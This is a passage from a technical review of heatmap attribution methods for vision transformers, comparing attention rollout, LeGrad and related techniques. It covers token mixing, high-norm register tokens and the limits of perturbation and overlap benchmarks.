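At every depth, the measured values are only 1.4 to 1.8 times those for uniform attention. The fixed residual share of one half therefore seems to determine most of the decline, and the learned attention seems to change it little. However, averaging over people can hide differences between rows, so a single person's table may have a larger coefficient.

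The networks predicted age about equally well at every depth, explaining 69% to 70% of the variance, while the coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000. The deeper networks' accuracy therefore didn't depend on differences between their rollout rows.

Biccari and colleagues also summed the absolute differences between the average row v and a perfectly even row, for both trained networks and networks with random weights. The sum was between 0.13 and 0.16 after training and about 0.018 with random weights. Training therefore affects which variables get more weight in the common row, but moving only 7% to 8% of the trained row's weight would make it even. They didn't compare κ between trained and random networks, so the experiment can't show whether training speeds up the convergence.

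To see whether the favoured variables matter for the prediction, they ranked the variables by their share of the common row and compared the result with SHAP, a family of methods for estimating each input's Shapley value for the model's output. On average, the two rankings shared between 50% and 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, while two random rankings would share about 8%. But the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero.

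A nearly flat row may partly explain this, because very small differences then decide the order of most variables. These differences can't be pure noise, though, since rollout rankings from separate training runs correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80. Rollout seems to measure something fairly stable that, outside the top few variables, has little to do with SHAP's estimate of contribution. The SHAP values are also approximations, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that rollout is wrong.

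Biccari and colleagues warn that neither a small coefficient nor an uneven common row shows that a model relies on the variables rollout weights most heavily. They use rollout only to diagnose how attention routes information between tokens.

Their networks differ from image classifiers, so the measured values don't carry over directly. Some heads in the first layers of a ViT attend mainly to nearby patches, so the rows for distant patches stay different for longer. Knights found very diffuse rollout maps in a ViT-B/16, which is at least consistent with a similar process. But in Abnar and Zuidema's text model, rollout's agreement with blank-out kept rising up to the sixth and last layer, so a product of a few layers can still be useful.

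### Do the tokens become alike as well?

If all tokens in a network became alike, it would be correct for their rollout rows to be the same. The tokens do become alike in the network that repeats layer 1 of the three-token example, where the three tokens' values are within 2% of one another after 12 layers.

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that attention can have this effect on the tokens themselves. In a network with attention but no residual connections or MLPs, the tokens converge to a single shared vector under certain conditions on the weights and inputs. Ordinary products of tables whose rows sum to 1 shrink differences by a roughly constant factor per layer. In pure attention, each layer instead cubes the remaining difference, up to a constant factor, because the network computes its attention weights from the tokens. As the tokens become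 more similar, so do the rows of the next attention map, which then mixes the tokens even faster.

Dong and colleagues then removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. The tokens quickly became alike, whereas they stayed distinct in the complete models. MLPs can slow this convergence in theory, but normalization doesn't prevent it. None of these models is a ViT, and removing the connections also gives the MLPs inputs they weren't trained on.

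Rollout includes the residual connection, but its rows still converge because it describes each token by a single set of proportions. A real token is a vector with many entries, so attention can add shared content in one direction and leave the token's own content intact in another. Dong and colleagues use this to show that a network with residual connections can preserve the differences between tokens through any number of layers.

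Suppose that in the ViT with the dog patch, each patch stores its own content in the first entry of its token, and attention in layers 1 to 11 only writes averages into the second entry. In layer 12, CLS copies the first entries of the tokens it attends to, and the classifier reads the result. If all patches store equally large values, the dog patch supplies about half of the class score. Rollout gives it about 0.5% of the total weight, because rollout assumes that eleven layers of averaging have diluted everything at that position.

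A method that follows individual entries, such as relevance propagation, could trace this correctly. The dilution therefore comes from multiplying attention weights and isn't inherent to tracing.

Dong and colleagues also tested how much information travels by long routes. They trained small transformers on three tasks: memorizing random labels, sorting letters, and finding which points in a set lie on its outer boundary. After training, they kept only the routes that pass through a given number of attention steps and measured the accuracy. Routes with one step reached more than 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing.

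All three models have six layers. Rollout would give only 9% of its weight to routes with one attention step and 89% to routes with two or more. If ViTs rely on short routes to a similar degree, rollout puts most of its weight on the wrong routes. This extrapolates from small models on artificial tasks, but it agrees with the larger residual shares researchers have measured in trained networks.

### Attention as a random walk

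A table with non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1 also describes a Markov chain, a random walk in which the next step depends only on the current position. The walker moves from one token to another with a probability equal to the attention weight. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, note that multiplying the maps of successive layers gives a walk whose probabilities change at every step.

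In rollout, the walk starts at the final CLS token and steps back from layer 12 to layer 1. The end point of a long walk tends to depend little on where it began and mostly on its last steps, which here use the network's first layers. This is why the uneven attention in layer 1 outweighed CLS's attention to the dog patch.

Adding the identity matrix makes the walker stay where it is half of the time. Erel and colleagues show that if a walk uses the same attention map at every step, these pauses make it settle more slowly but don't change where it settles. With layer 1 of the three-token network, the walk ends up at P 20% of the time and at Q 80%, with or without the identity matrix.

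Multiplication can also improve a map before it erases the differences. Patches that show similar things often attend mostly to one another, so a walker that enters such a group, which Erel and colleagues call metastable, stays there for many steps. A few steps spread the weight over the whole group and scatter stray attention elsewhere, but after many more the walker eventually leaves.

They tested this on FLUX, a transformer-based image generator, by taking two steps within the same attention map and using the resulting maps to outline objects in 4,276 images. The average precision was 94.3, against 87.2 for a comparable one-step map. Their version also gave more weight to heads in which the walk settles slowly, so the second step may account for only part of the gain.

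The walk settles on a distribution that Erel and colleagues call TokenRank, after the PageRank method for ranking web pages. It corresponds to the row that repeats throughout a fully converged product, but it comes from a single attention map instead of twelve different ones. The researchers tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images by blocking attention to the highest-ranked tokens first. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve relative to the intact model, so a lower value means that the ranking found tokens that matter more. DINOv1 and DINOv2 are ViTs trained without labels.

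| Tokens ranked by | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Attention from CLS | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

A converged row can thus contain useful information even though it no longer depends on the starting token. For the standard ViTs, however, repeating the step until the walk converges improves on a single step by only 0.01. TokenRank also gives no class-specific result, and it ranks the tokens within one layer without tracing them back to the image.

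### Skipping the early layers

If a product depends too heavily on the first layers, one can stop the trace before it reaches them or add maps instead of multiplying them. *SkipPLUS* does both. Its simpler version, PLUS, runs an attribution method from every layer to the output and adds the resulting maps, so only one of them traces the prediction through the whole network. SkipPLUS adds only the maps that start in the second half of the network, which is the last 6 layers of a 12-layer ViT or the last 12 of a 24-layer one.

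Part of the motivation is a problem the paper calls vanishing attributions. Multiplying small numbers over many layers can leave a map that is almost all zeros. This happened to ALTI, the vector-based method for text models, when it used rollout to combine the layers of a ViT-Base with patches of 8 by 8 pixels. ALTI sets some entries in each layer's table to zero, and the final map did worse than a random ranking. On EVA Large, a bigger ViT, ALTI was competitive. GlobEnc, another method from text research, showed the opposite pattern and failed on EVA Large.

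These failures differ from the convergence of rows in plain rollout, where each row's weights always sum to 1 and can only spread out. With gradient-weighted rollout, attributions didn't vanish on any of the models tested, and replacing the product with a sum made little difference. Both results fit Cui and Fan's argument that the method's higher-order products contribute very little on such models.

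The early layers can also make a trace noisy without repeated multiplication. DecompX, a successor to ALTI and GlobEnc, follows the parts of each token through to the output without first making a table for every layer. This trace is more exact and avoids the dilution of rollout, but its maps were still noisy when it started near the input. Starting later improved them considerably.

The evaluation tested EVA Large, the ViT-Base with small patches, and a ViT that detects abnormalities in bone X-rays, using 5,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall, and significantly better than DecompX alone. But another method that sums over layers did slightly better on EVA Large when the test added patches instead of removing them.

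The researchers also tried leaving out different numbers of early layers. The first and middle layers stood out as starting points, so the case for skipping exactly half the network rests on these experiments. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that skips fewer early layers, starting at layer 4 in 12-layer models and layer 8 in 24-layer models.

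Stopping early has a drawback that these scores may not reveal. A trace that ends partway through the network assigns credit to positions there, and the heatmap shows that credit on the patches where those positions started. In the original three-token network, stopping between the two layers ranks P above Q, the same error that Cui and Fan's cumulative asset holdings produce.

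## Whether a patch position still stands for its image region

Per-layer methods can credit the wrong patch in every layer, just as a trace that stops partway can. For example, LeGrad scores the token at position 57 in layer 10 and colours patch 57, which is right only if that token still represents patch 57. Rollout was developed because this assumption, called token identity, can fail.

It fails in the three-token network after a single layer. Position P then holds 2.8, of which 1.6, or 57%, came from patch Q. LeGrad's layer 2 score for a position equals the position's content in this network, so each score splits by origin in the same way:

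| Position | LeGrad score in layer 2 | from patch P | from patch Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Q | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Sum | 6.6 | 1.4 | 5.2 |

LeGrad credits P with 2.8, but only 1.4 of the layer's credit came from patch P. Moving the credit to the right patches raises Q's share over both layers from 60% to 75%, but Q's true share of the output is 64%. LeGrad's original 60% is close to this partly because two errors offset each other. LeGrad credits P with content from Q, and it counts position Q in full although CLS barely reads it. Attention times gradient accounts for what CLS reads, and the same correction there gives exactly 1.22 for P and 2.20 for Q.

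### Tracing a token back to its input

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticize methods that sum the attention to one position over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of inputs in each layer. They tested whether tokens could still be identified in BERT-base, a 12-layer text model, using 21,723 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map from that layer's tokens back to the input tokens. They then checked whether the input token nearest to the map's output, among those in the same passage, was the right one. After the last layer, it was right for 93% of tokens.

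They also measured how much of each token comes from its own input. For the token at position j after layer l, the share of input i is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ / ∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ / ∂xₖ‖

where eⱼ is the token, xᵢ is the input, and the bars denote the size of the gradient. The median share of a token's own input was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, some other input had a larger share than the token's own in 30% of cases.

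A token can be easy to trace to its original input even when it consists mostly of other inputs. The passages averaged 58 tokens, so a share of 10.7% is about six times an even share, which may be enough to pick the right input from a short list. A heatmap, however, should credit the content the classifier used, and that content could be in the other 89%.

The measured share also describes sensitivity rather than content. In the three-token network, the value at position P after layer 1 changes by 1.2 for each unit change in input P and by 0.8 for each unit change in input Q. The formula therefore gives P a 60% share of its own position, while its share of the content is 43%.

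Mixing between tokens distorts a heatmap less if tokens draw mainly on their neighbours, because the misplaced credit is then close to where it belongs. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's tokens, on average, take most of their context from nearby tokens, with exceptions such as the CLS token.

### How local patch tokens stay

Raghu and colleagues tested whether ViT tokens still correspond to their own patches by comparing tokens from the final block with input patches at every location. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when the same images are similar in both sets of vectors. Tokens from the interior of the image most resembled their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled patches elsewhere along the edge. Localization was much weaker in a ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of using CLS, so the evidence that tokens keep their identity depends on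 how the model produces its prediction.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, studied individual entries of the vectors inside the MLP of a ViT-B/16. One entry in layer 5 responded to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active at almost all the gravel patches and inactive at the lizard. They found similar maps in deep layers, although their examples are the images that activate an entry most strongly. Such maps support per-layer methods more directly than a nearest-neighbour test does, because they show that particular content stays at the patches where it appears in the image.

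In the last layer, however, an entry that responded to shopping carts was active fairly evenly across the whole picture, and Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that this layer works like a learned average over all patches. They say this contradicts Raghu's finding. The two results may be compatible, since a token can receive the same global content as every other token and still keep a trace of its own patch in other directions.

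This late mixing harms LeGrad less than one might expect, because the gradient for layer 12 depends on value vectors that the network computes from the tokens entering that layer. If tokens stay local through layer 11, the layer 12 map still lines up with the right patches. SigLIP is different because LeGrad uses the attention of its final pooling step, which takes the tokens after they leave the layer.

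In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, locality declines more gradually. Some learned features mark a token's position in the image. They respond to single patches, rows or columns in early layers and to larger areas in deeper layers. An early feature for L-shaped corners responds only when the whole corner falls inside one patch.

### Background tokens that lose their patch

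The assumption fails much more severely for a small group of tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the length (norm) of the final patch tokens in DINOv2 ViT-g/14. Most had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150 and were roughly ten times as long as the rest. In an image with 256 patches, that would be about six tokens. Their norms separate from the others' around layer 15 of 40, and they sit mostly on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

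Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to recover a token's position and its patch's pixels. The models predicted the position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens, and their pixel errors were also larger for the high-norm group. But high-norm tokens did better than ordinary ones when the researchers used a single token to classify the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photographs, accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary token, 79.1% with a high-norm token and 87.3% with CLS. They interpret these results to mean that the network discards the content of uninformative patches and uses those patches' tokens to store information about the whole image.

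If so, a heatmap that colours a background patch because of its high-norm token shows where the network stores information. The object this information describes may be elsewhere in the image.

The poor recovery of position and pixels may instead arise because a linear model fitted mostly to ordinary tokens handles vectors ten times as long badly, even if they contain the information. An experiment in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) makes a real loss more likely. It used about 1,000 photographs in which misleading text covers part of an object. The text fooled CLIP in 50.5% of cases. Inducing high norms at the patches containing the text largely stopped their content from influencing the prediction. The text then fooled CLIP in only 7.5% of cases, about the same as the 7.6% obtained by painting over it.

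Jiang and colleagues also found that in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the high norms appear after the MLP of layer 6, and that fewer than ten of that layer's neurons seem to produce them. Rollout leaves out the MLP, so it misses this change and still represents the token as the mixture that attention produced.

### Which models have them

Darcet and colleagues tested six sizes of DINOv2 and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest, from ViT-Large upwards. The tokens appeared only after a third of DINOv2's training. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a ViT trained with labels, had them at both Base and Large sizes, while the original DINO had none.

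*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, confirms that model size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens appear. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many of them as the larger OpenCLIP-H. PVT-b2, a ViT that shrinks its patch grid in stages and has only 25 million parameters, also had a distinct group of high-norm tokens.

The replication labels the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model as high-norm. Because this cutoff was chosen rather than measured, it also marks tokens in DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers. The table compares these tokens with the others after the last layer.

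| Model | Position correct: ordinary / high-norm | Pixel error: ordinary / high-norm | Image class correct: ordinary / high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |

In the first three models, high-norm tokens are worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing pixels and better for classifying the image. The position results are mixed. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for the original claim, but its high-norm tokens gave the correct position slightly more often than ordinary tokens did. The high-norm tokens still had a larger average error (6.4 patches compared with 3.9).

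The ordinary tokens are more worrying for per-layer heatmaps because there are many more of them. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, a linear model could place only about 7% of them correctly. Its average error was about four patches, compared with 5.35 for always guessing the centre of the image. In DINOv2-G, the average error for ordinary tokens was 0.67 patches on a much finer grid. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the difference to DINOv2's training, which includes predicting the content of hidden patches.

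A token that has lost its position may still hold its patch's content. BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, as Brunner and colleagues note, yet its tokens remain traceable. The probes also used tokens from the last layer's output, where Ghiasi's results suggest the most mixing. Even so, good localization in DINOv2 is weak evidence that OpenCLIP, which Bousselham and colleagues used for many of their tests, localizes well.

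### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues propose adding tokens to the network, called registers, that belong to no patch. They enter the sequence beside CLS, and the network discards them at the end. In models trained this way, the high norms moved entirely into the registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, though the researchers generally used four. The ordinary patch tokens barely changed. A linear model recovered the position of 66.3% of them without registers and 65.8% with them.

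In the 2026 replication, DINOv2 models with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than those without. Jiang and colleagues avoid retraining by adding one blank token to a trained model and redirecting to it the activity of the neurons that produce high-norm tokens. Switching these neurons off instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so the network depends on the high-norm tokens even though they spoil its heatmaps.

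Registers don't remove every source of misleading attention. Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2-L that received heavy attention but did not have high norms, so checking token norms would miss them.

LeGrad's response to high-norm tokens depends on their value vectors, because its gradient for a token measures how far the transformed value points towards the class. If these tokens carry class information into attention, LeGrad will highlight the background. If their value vectors are close to zero, the gradient will also be close to zero for every class.

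Darcet and colleagues report some evidence for the second case in OpenCLIP. The artifacts appeared as background spots in maps built from keys and queries, but not in maps built from values. The researchers suggest that the value matrix filters the artifacts out. If so, LeGrad would give these tokens scores close to zero, and the heavy attention they receive would contribute almost nothing. But this observation comes from inspecting maps by eye for one type of model, and the same filtering may not occur in DINOv2 or SigLIP.

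### Reading middle layers with the final classifier

LeGrad applies the final classifier to the average of all tokens in every layer, so its second assumption is that this classifier also works on the earlier layers. Researchers who study language models use the same procedure, known as the logit lens, to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

The assumption holds well for the last layer. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier of a ViT-B/16, which was trained on the CLS token, and applied it to individual patch tokens. It classified 75.75% of images correctly on average across patch positions and 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% for CLS. Averaging patch tokens is therefore reasonable in this network's last layer.

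Their second experiment shows how the assumption can fail earlier. They kept CLS out of the first eleven layers, so patches exchanged information only with one another. Before layer 12, they inserted a CLS token that was the same for every image because it had been computed without one. The network still classified 78.61% of images correctly.

In this altered network, applying the classifier to CLS after layer 11 would give the same scores for every image, even though the patches already hold enough evidence for a good prediction. LeGrad's average includes those patches, but the classifier may not be able to use their evidence until layer 12's value matrices and MLP transform it. The experiment shows that the evidence exists before layer 12, but not which directions it occupies.

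The early layers contain less information that the classifier can use. In the residual replacement study, researchers labelled 200 learned features in each layer of three ViTs. Early features mostly represented colours, lines and other patterns within a patch, while features for object parts and whole objects became common in later layers.

Brunner and colleagues give some indirect support for reading backwards through the layers. They trained a map from tokens to inputs on layer 12 of a text model, and it also worked well on earlier layers, but a map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12. Late layers therefore seem to keep some directions that early layers already use. However, the map recovered words, and a direction that identifies a word does not necessarily indicate a class.

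The two assumptions are hardest to satisfy at opposite ends of the network. Tokens are most local in early layers, where the classifier can get little from them. The classifier can use them best at the end, where patches have exchanged the most information. In Ghiasi's ViT-B/16, the layers just before the last look most suitable, provided the classifier can use their tokens. Users can check this for their own model by measuring the classifier's accuracy on each layer's average token. If accuracy is near chance, there is little reason to include that layer in the heatmap.

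### Credit left on the class token

LeGrad leaves the class token's score out of the heatmap because that token never stood for a patch. In layer 2 of the three-token network, this discards a score of 0.9, or 12% of the layer's total. All of that score came from the patches, 0.3 from P and 0.6 from Q.

Whether this loses credit depends on what a method records. Attention times gradient, restricted to the CLS rows, records content when CLS reads it from a patch position. In the three-token network, the content CLS reads in layer 1 contributes 1.08 to the output and the content it reads in layer 2 contributes 2.34, which add up to the full 3.42. Adding the weight of CLS on itself would count some of that contribution twice.

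A method that records what each position holds loses some of the patches' credit. Before layer 2, CLS already holds 1.08 of the output, so a map of that layer can give the patches only 68%. Cui and Fan therefore sum over layers. This credits the patches for what they held earlier but doesn't trace the content of CLS back to them.

LeGrad's scores are not amounts of the output, so the loss has no exact size. The loss matters little if CLS collects most of its evidence in the last layer, as Ghiasi and colleagues conclude. When they kept CLS away from the patches until that layer, their network's accuracy fell by 5.6 points. This suggests that what CLS collects in earlier layers has some value, although part of the drop may come from inserting a token that the last layer had never received before.

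High-norm tokens raise the same problem, because they also collect information from the whole image. In a model without registers, their scores stay in the heatmap at the wrong place. In a model with registers, a per-layer method has to drop the register columns along with CLS, so their credit disappears from the map. A tracing method can follow the registers back to the patches they read, so it keeps this credit if its proportions are right.

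Both approaches therefore still rely on assumptions about what the residual stream contains:

| | Attention rollout | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a patch position in a deep layer | A mixture of patches in the proportions given by attention and a fixed residual share | Mainly the content of its own patch |
| Changes made by the MLP | They leave the mixture unchanged | They leave the content at the right place in the image |
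| Class evidence in middle layers | No assumption | The final classifier can read it |
| Patch content already on CLS or registers | Attention weights show which patches it came from | Leaving it out doesn't distort the ranking of patches |

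## What the tests show, and how far to trust them

Rollout and LeGrad rest on different assumptions about the residual stream, and neither set holds exactly in a trained ViT. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real photograph, so researchers test for properties that a good heatmap should have. Removing the patches the heatmap ranks highest should change the prediction, its bright area should cover the object in question, and a small change to the image should barely change the heatmap.

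### What each test can show

A perturbation test removes image patches in the order a heatmap ranks them and records how the model's accuracy, or its probability for the predicted class, falls. Researchers run it once removing the highest-ranked patches first and once removing the lowest-ranked first. A random ranking would give the same area under the curve on average in both runs, so the gap between the two areas shows how much better than chance the heatmap does.

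Only this test checks whether the highlighted patches affect the prediction. It can still miss patches that the model used. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the prediction, removing one changes little, even though evidence from both reached the classifier.

An overlap test compares the heatmap with an outline that a person drew around the object. It suits users who want to find something named in a prompt. Using it to test an explanation assumes that the model relies on the same parts of the image as a person would. If a model recognizes boats partly by the water around them, an accurate heatmap includes the water and scores lower as a result.

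A stability test adds a little noise to the image and measures how much the heatmap changes. Large changes are a warning sign if the prediction stays the same. But a method that produces the same heatmap for every image gets a perfect score, so stability doesn't show that a heatmap is right.

### Rollout and LeGrad on OpenCLIP models

Bousselham and colleagues ran perturbation tests on four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open-source family of CLIP models, using the ImageNet validation set. They occluded up to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Each cell below gives the area for occluding the lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better), then the area for occluding the highest-ranked first (lower is better). The class-specific methods explain the true class.

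| Model | Rollout | Raw attention | Gradient-weighted rollout | TextSpan | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 44.4 / 23.0 | 47.0 / 20.2 | 49.3 / 17.7 | 52.8 / 14.3 | 52.3 / 14.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 40.5 / 29.5 | 47.1 / 23.5 | 50.4 / 20.1 | 54.4 / 16.1 | 54.5 / 15.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 49.4 / 32.9 | 54.4 / 29.3 | 56.6 / 26.2 | 61.9 / 19.1 | 61.7 / 18.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 38.4 / 48.7 | 56.6 / 31.3 | 58.3 / 28.5 | 65.0 / 21.1 | 64.7 / 20.3 |

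LeGrad beats rollout at every model size, whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. On ViT-bigG/14, the largest model, rollout does worse than a random ranking would. Removing its highest-ranked pixels first leaves an area of 48.7, while removing its lowest-ranked pixels first leaves only 38.4, so the model depends more on the pixels that rollout ranks lowest.

Rollout's gap between the two areas falls from 21.3 points on ViT-B/16 to 11.0 on ViT-L/14, rises to 16.5 on ViT-H/14, then drops to −10.3 on ViT-bigG/14. Depth alone can't explain these results, because ViT-H/14 has more layers than ViT-L/14 but a larger gap. Rollout's rows converge in deep networks, which could bring the gap close to zero but doesn't explain a negative one.

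Attention to high-norm background tokens may cause the negative gap by leading rollout to rank background patches above the object. Another possible cause is the shape of the removed areas. If rollout's highest scores lie on scattered patches and its lowest on connected regions, removing the scattered patches may harm the model's predictions less, whatever they show. Bousselham and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

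Comparing single areas across models can also mislead. When the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, LeGrad's area rises from 14.0 on ViT-B/16 to 20.3 on ViT-bigG/14. A higher area on this test normally suggests a worse explanation, but this rise probably occurs because the larger model stays accurate with more of the image missing, whichever pixels go first. LeGrad's gap between the two removal orders grows from 38.3 to 44.4 points.

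TextSpan, an earlier method for CLIP-like models, is within one point of LeGrad in every comparison. It adds up how well the features in intermediate layers match a text prompt, and uses no gradients. A method can therefore score well on these models without measuring sensitivity to attention. LeGrad's practical advantage is speed, as it processes 96 images per second on ViT-B/16 compared with 3.8 for TextSpan.

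Part of LeGrad's lead over rollout comes from being given the correct class. The test measures accuracy against the true class, and LeGrad's maps in the table explain that class even when the model predicts another. Rollout can't use the true class. When LeGrad explains the predicted class instead, it scores 50.2 and 15.1 on ViT-B/16, and its lead over rollout shrinks from 7.9 to 5.9 points in the first order and from 9.1 to 8.0 in the second.

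### Results for other ViTs

The supplement to the LeGrad paper adds a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet as an ordinary classifier. The next table compares it with SigLIP.

| Method | ImageNet ViT-B/16 | SigLIP-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.6 / 24.0 | 44.4 / 25.9 |
| Rollout | 53.1 / 20.1 | 47.8 / 25.7 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 55.7 / 16.8 | 49.1 / 21.2 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 / 14.1 | 51.7 / 17.6 |

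LeGrad is still the best method, but rollout does much better on the ImageNet classifier than on any OpenCLIP model, with a gap of 33.0 points. Rollout clearly beats raw attention on the classifier but loses to it at all four OpenCLIP sizes. The supplement's text obscures this result because its argument that simple methods can outperform GradCAM seems to cite rollout's 53.1 as raw attention's score.

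On this classifier, LeGrad beats gradient-weighted rollout by 0.7 points when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first and by 2.6 when the highest-ranked are removed first. This is weak evidence on whether multiplying layers works better than adding them. If Cui and Fan are right, gradient-weighted rollout already behaves almost like a sum on such models. The two methods also differ in whether they multiply gradients by attention and in which score they differentiate.

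The SigLIP results for rollout are harder to interpret. Rollout's heatmap normally comes from the CLS row, which SigLIP doesn't have. Bousselham and colleagues say only that methods such as rollout needed no adaptation, so we can't tell which row or average they used.

### Overlap scores depend on the threshold

Bousselham and colleagues also tested how well heatmaps outline objects in 4,276 ImageNet images, using OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. They rescaled each map from 0 to 1 and marked every pixel above 0.5 as part of the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the marked and true regions, divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives the mean IoU (mIoU), the percentage of correctly marked pixels, and mean average precision (mAP), which depends on how the heatmap ranks pixels rather than on a single threshold.

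| Method | Pixels correct | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 60.6 | 40.6 | 74.5 |
| Raw attention | 65.7 | 43.8 | 76.1 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 69.2 | 47.5 | 78.3 |
| TextSpan | 73.0 | 40.3 | 81.4 |
| LeGrad | 77.5 | 58.7 | 82.5 |

LeGrad leads rollout by 18 points in mIoU and by 8 in average precision. The leads can differ this much because mIoU uses a fixed threshold. Suppose one background patch scores 1, all the object's patches score 0.4, and everything else scores 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 marks only the background patch, while a threshold of 0.3 marks the whole object and one wrong patch.

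TextSpan shows the same effect in real results. Its mIoU is slightly below rollout's, but its average precision is only about one point below LeGrad's. LeGrad's maps are clearly better suited to a threshold of 0.5, which is useful to anyone who wants outlines without tuning the threshold, but the methods differ less in how well they rank pixels.

The threshold probably matters even more for OpenImagesV7, where people labelled individual points as on or off an object. The test covers 36,702 images and 5,827 classes. With the same threshold of 0.5, LeGrad scores 48.4 on ViT-B/16, rollout 8.8 and raw attention 0.9, yet raw attention does better than rollout in both the perturbation test and the outline test on this model. A score below 1 suggests that very few labelled objects rose above the threshold at all, which would happen if a few background patches took most of the attention.

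Rollout is also at a disadvantage because the test requires a separate map for each object in a photograph, and rollout gives the same map for all of them. A low score shows that rollout is unsuitable for finding named objects, but not that it misrepresents which patches reached the output.

On SigLIP, LeGrad scores 25.4 in this test and rollout scores 0.07. The correction for SigLIP's background regions may have contributed to rollout's low score. It blanks any region that also scores high for an uninformative prompt, and rollout's map is the same for every prompt, so the correction would remove the map's brightest parts. Bousselham and colleagues don't say in the supplement whether they applied the correction to rollout.

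### Rollout on wafer maps and product photographs

Jia and colleagues judge rollout more favourably in their May 2026 audit of industrial inspection. They trained a small ViT from scratch on wafer maps, then set the highest-ranked pixels to zero step by step and measured the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On 198 wafer maps, rollout scored 0.22, compared with 0.49 for GradCAM on the same ViT and 0.48 for a random order.

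The comparison with the random order is good evidence that rollout finds pixels this model relies on. The comparison with GradCAM is weaker evidence, because GradCAM may have failed for a technical reason. Jia and colleagues applied it to the last transformer layer, and the example map they show is blank. Nishankar and colleagues explain that when a ViT classifies from CLS alone, the patch tokens leaving the last layer receive no gradient, so GradCAM has to use an earlier point. A blank map gives an arbitrary pixel ranking, which would explain why GradCAM scored so close to random.

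Jia and colleagues also tested attention from CLS in the last layer, averaged over the heads. Over three training runs, it scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.21 for rollout. Both methods use only attention weights and neither depends on the class, so the comparison isolates the benefit of following attention through all twelve layers, which is substantial on this model.

RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. It needs 4,000 forward passes per image, whereas rollout needs one. RISE scored 0.09, much better than rollout, so the model must rely on some pixels that rollout ranks too low.

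For a second dataset, Jia and colleagues used photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, with models that had already trained on ImageNet. The models had to decide whether an item was defective. Here the order of the models and their explanations reversed:

| Model and explanation | Wafer maps | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT with rollout | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Swin with GradCAM | 0.43 | 0.51 |
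| ResNet with GradCAM | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet with GradCAM | 0.53 | 0.67 |

This doesn't show that GradCAM would beat rollout on the ViT, because Jia and colleagues didn't run GradCAM on the ViT for the photographs. Scores from different networks also reflect how each network responds to blank pixels. A black patch on a photograph may look like damage, which would keep the probability of "defective" high whatever the heatmap shows. Jia and colleagues used a single training run for this dataset and treat the experiment as an exploration of where their earlier result might fail.

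Within the ViT, rollout still did better than last-layer attention on the photographs, scoring 0.77 against 0.86 (lower is better). RISE, the reference method, scored 0.66, but it was unreliable too. When Jia and colleagues used finer masks on 50 images, RISE's score for the ViT worsened to 0.99 with one mask size and 0.91 with another.

The photographs also came with outlines of the defects. Rollout on the ViT overlapped them best, scoring 0.24, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for GradCAM on the other networks. Yet the same pairing came last in the perturbation test. Either the ViT relies partly on something outside the outlines, or rollout covers the right region but ranks the pixels within it poorly.

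### What it means to remove a patch

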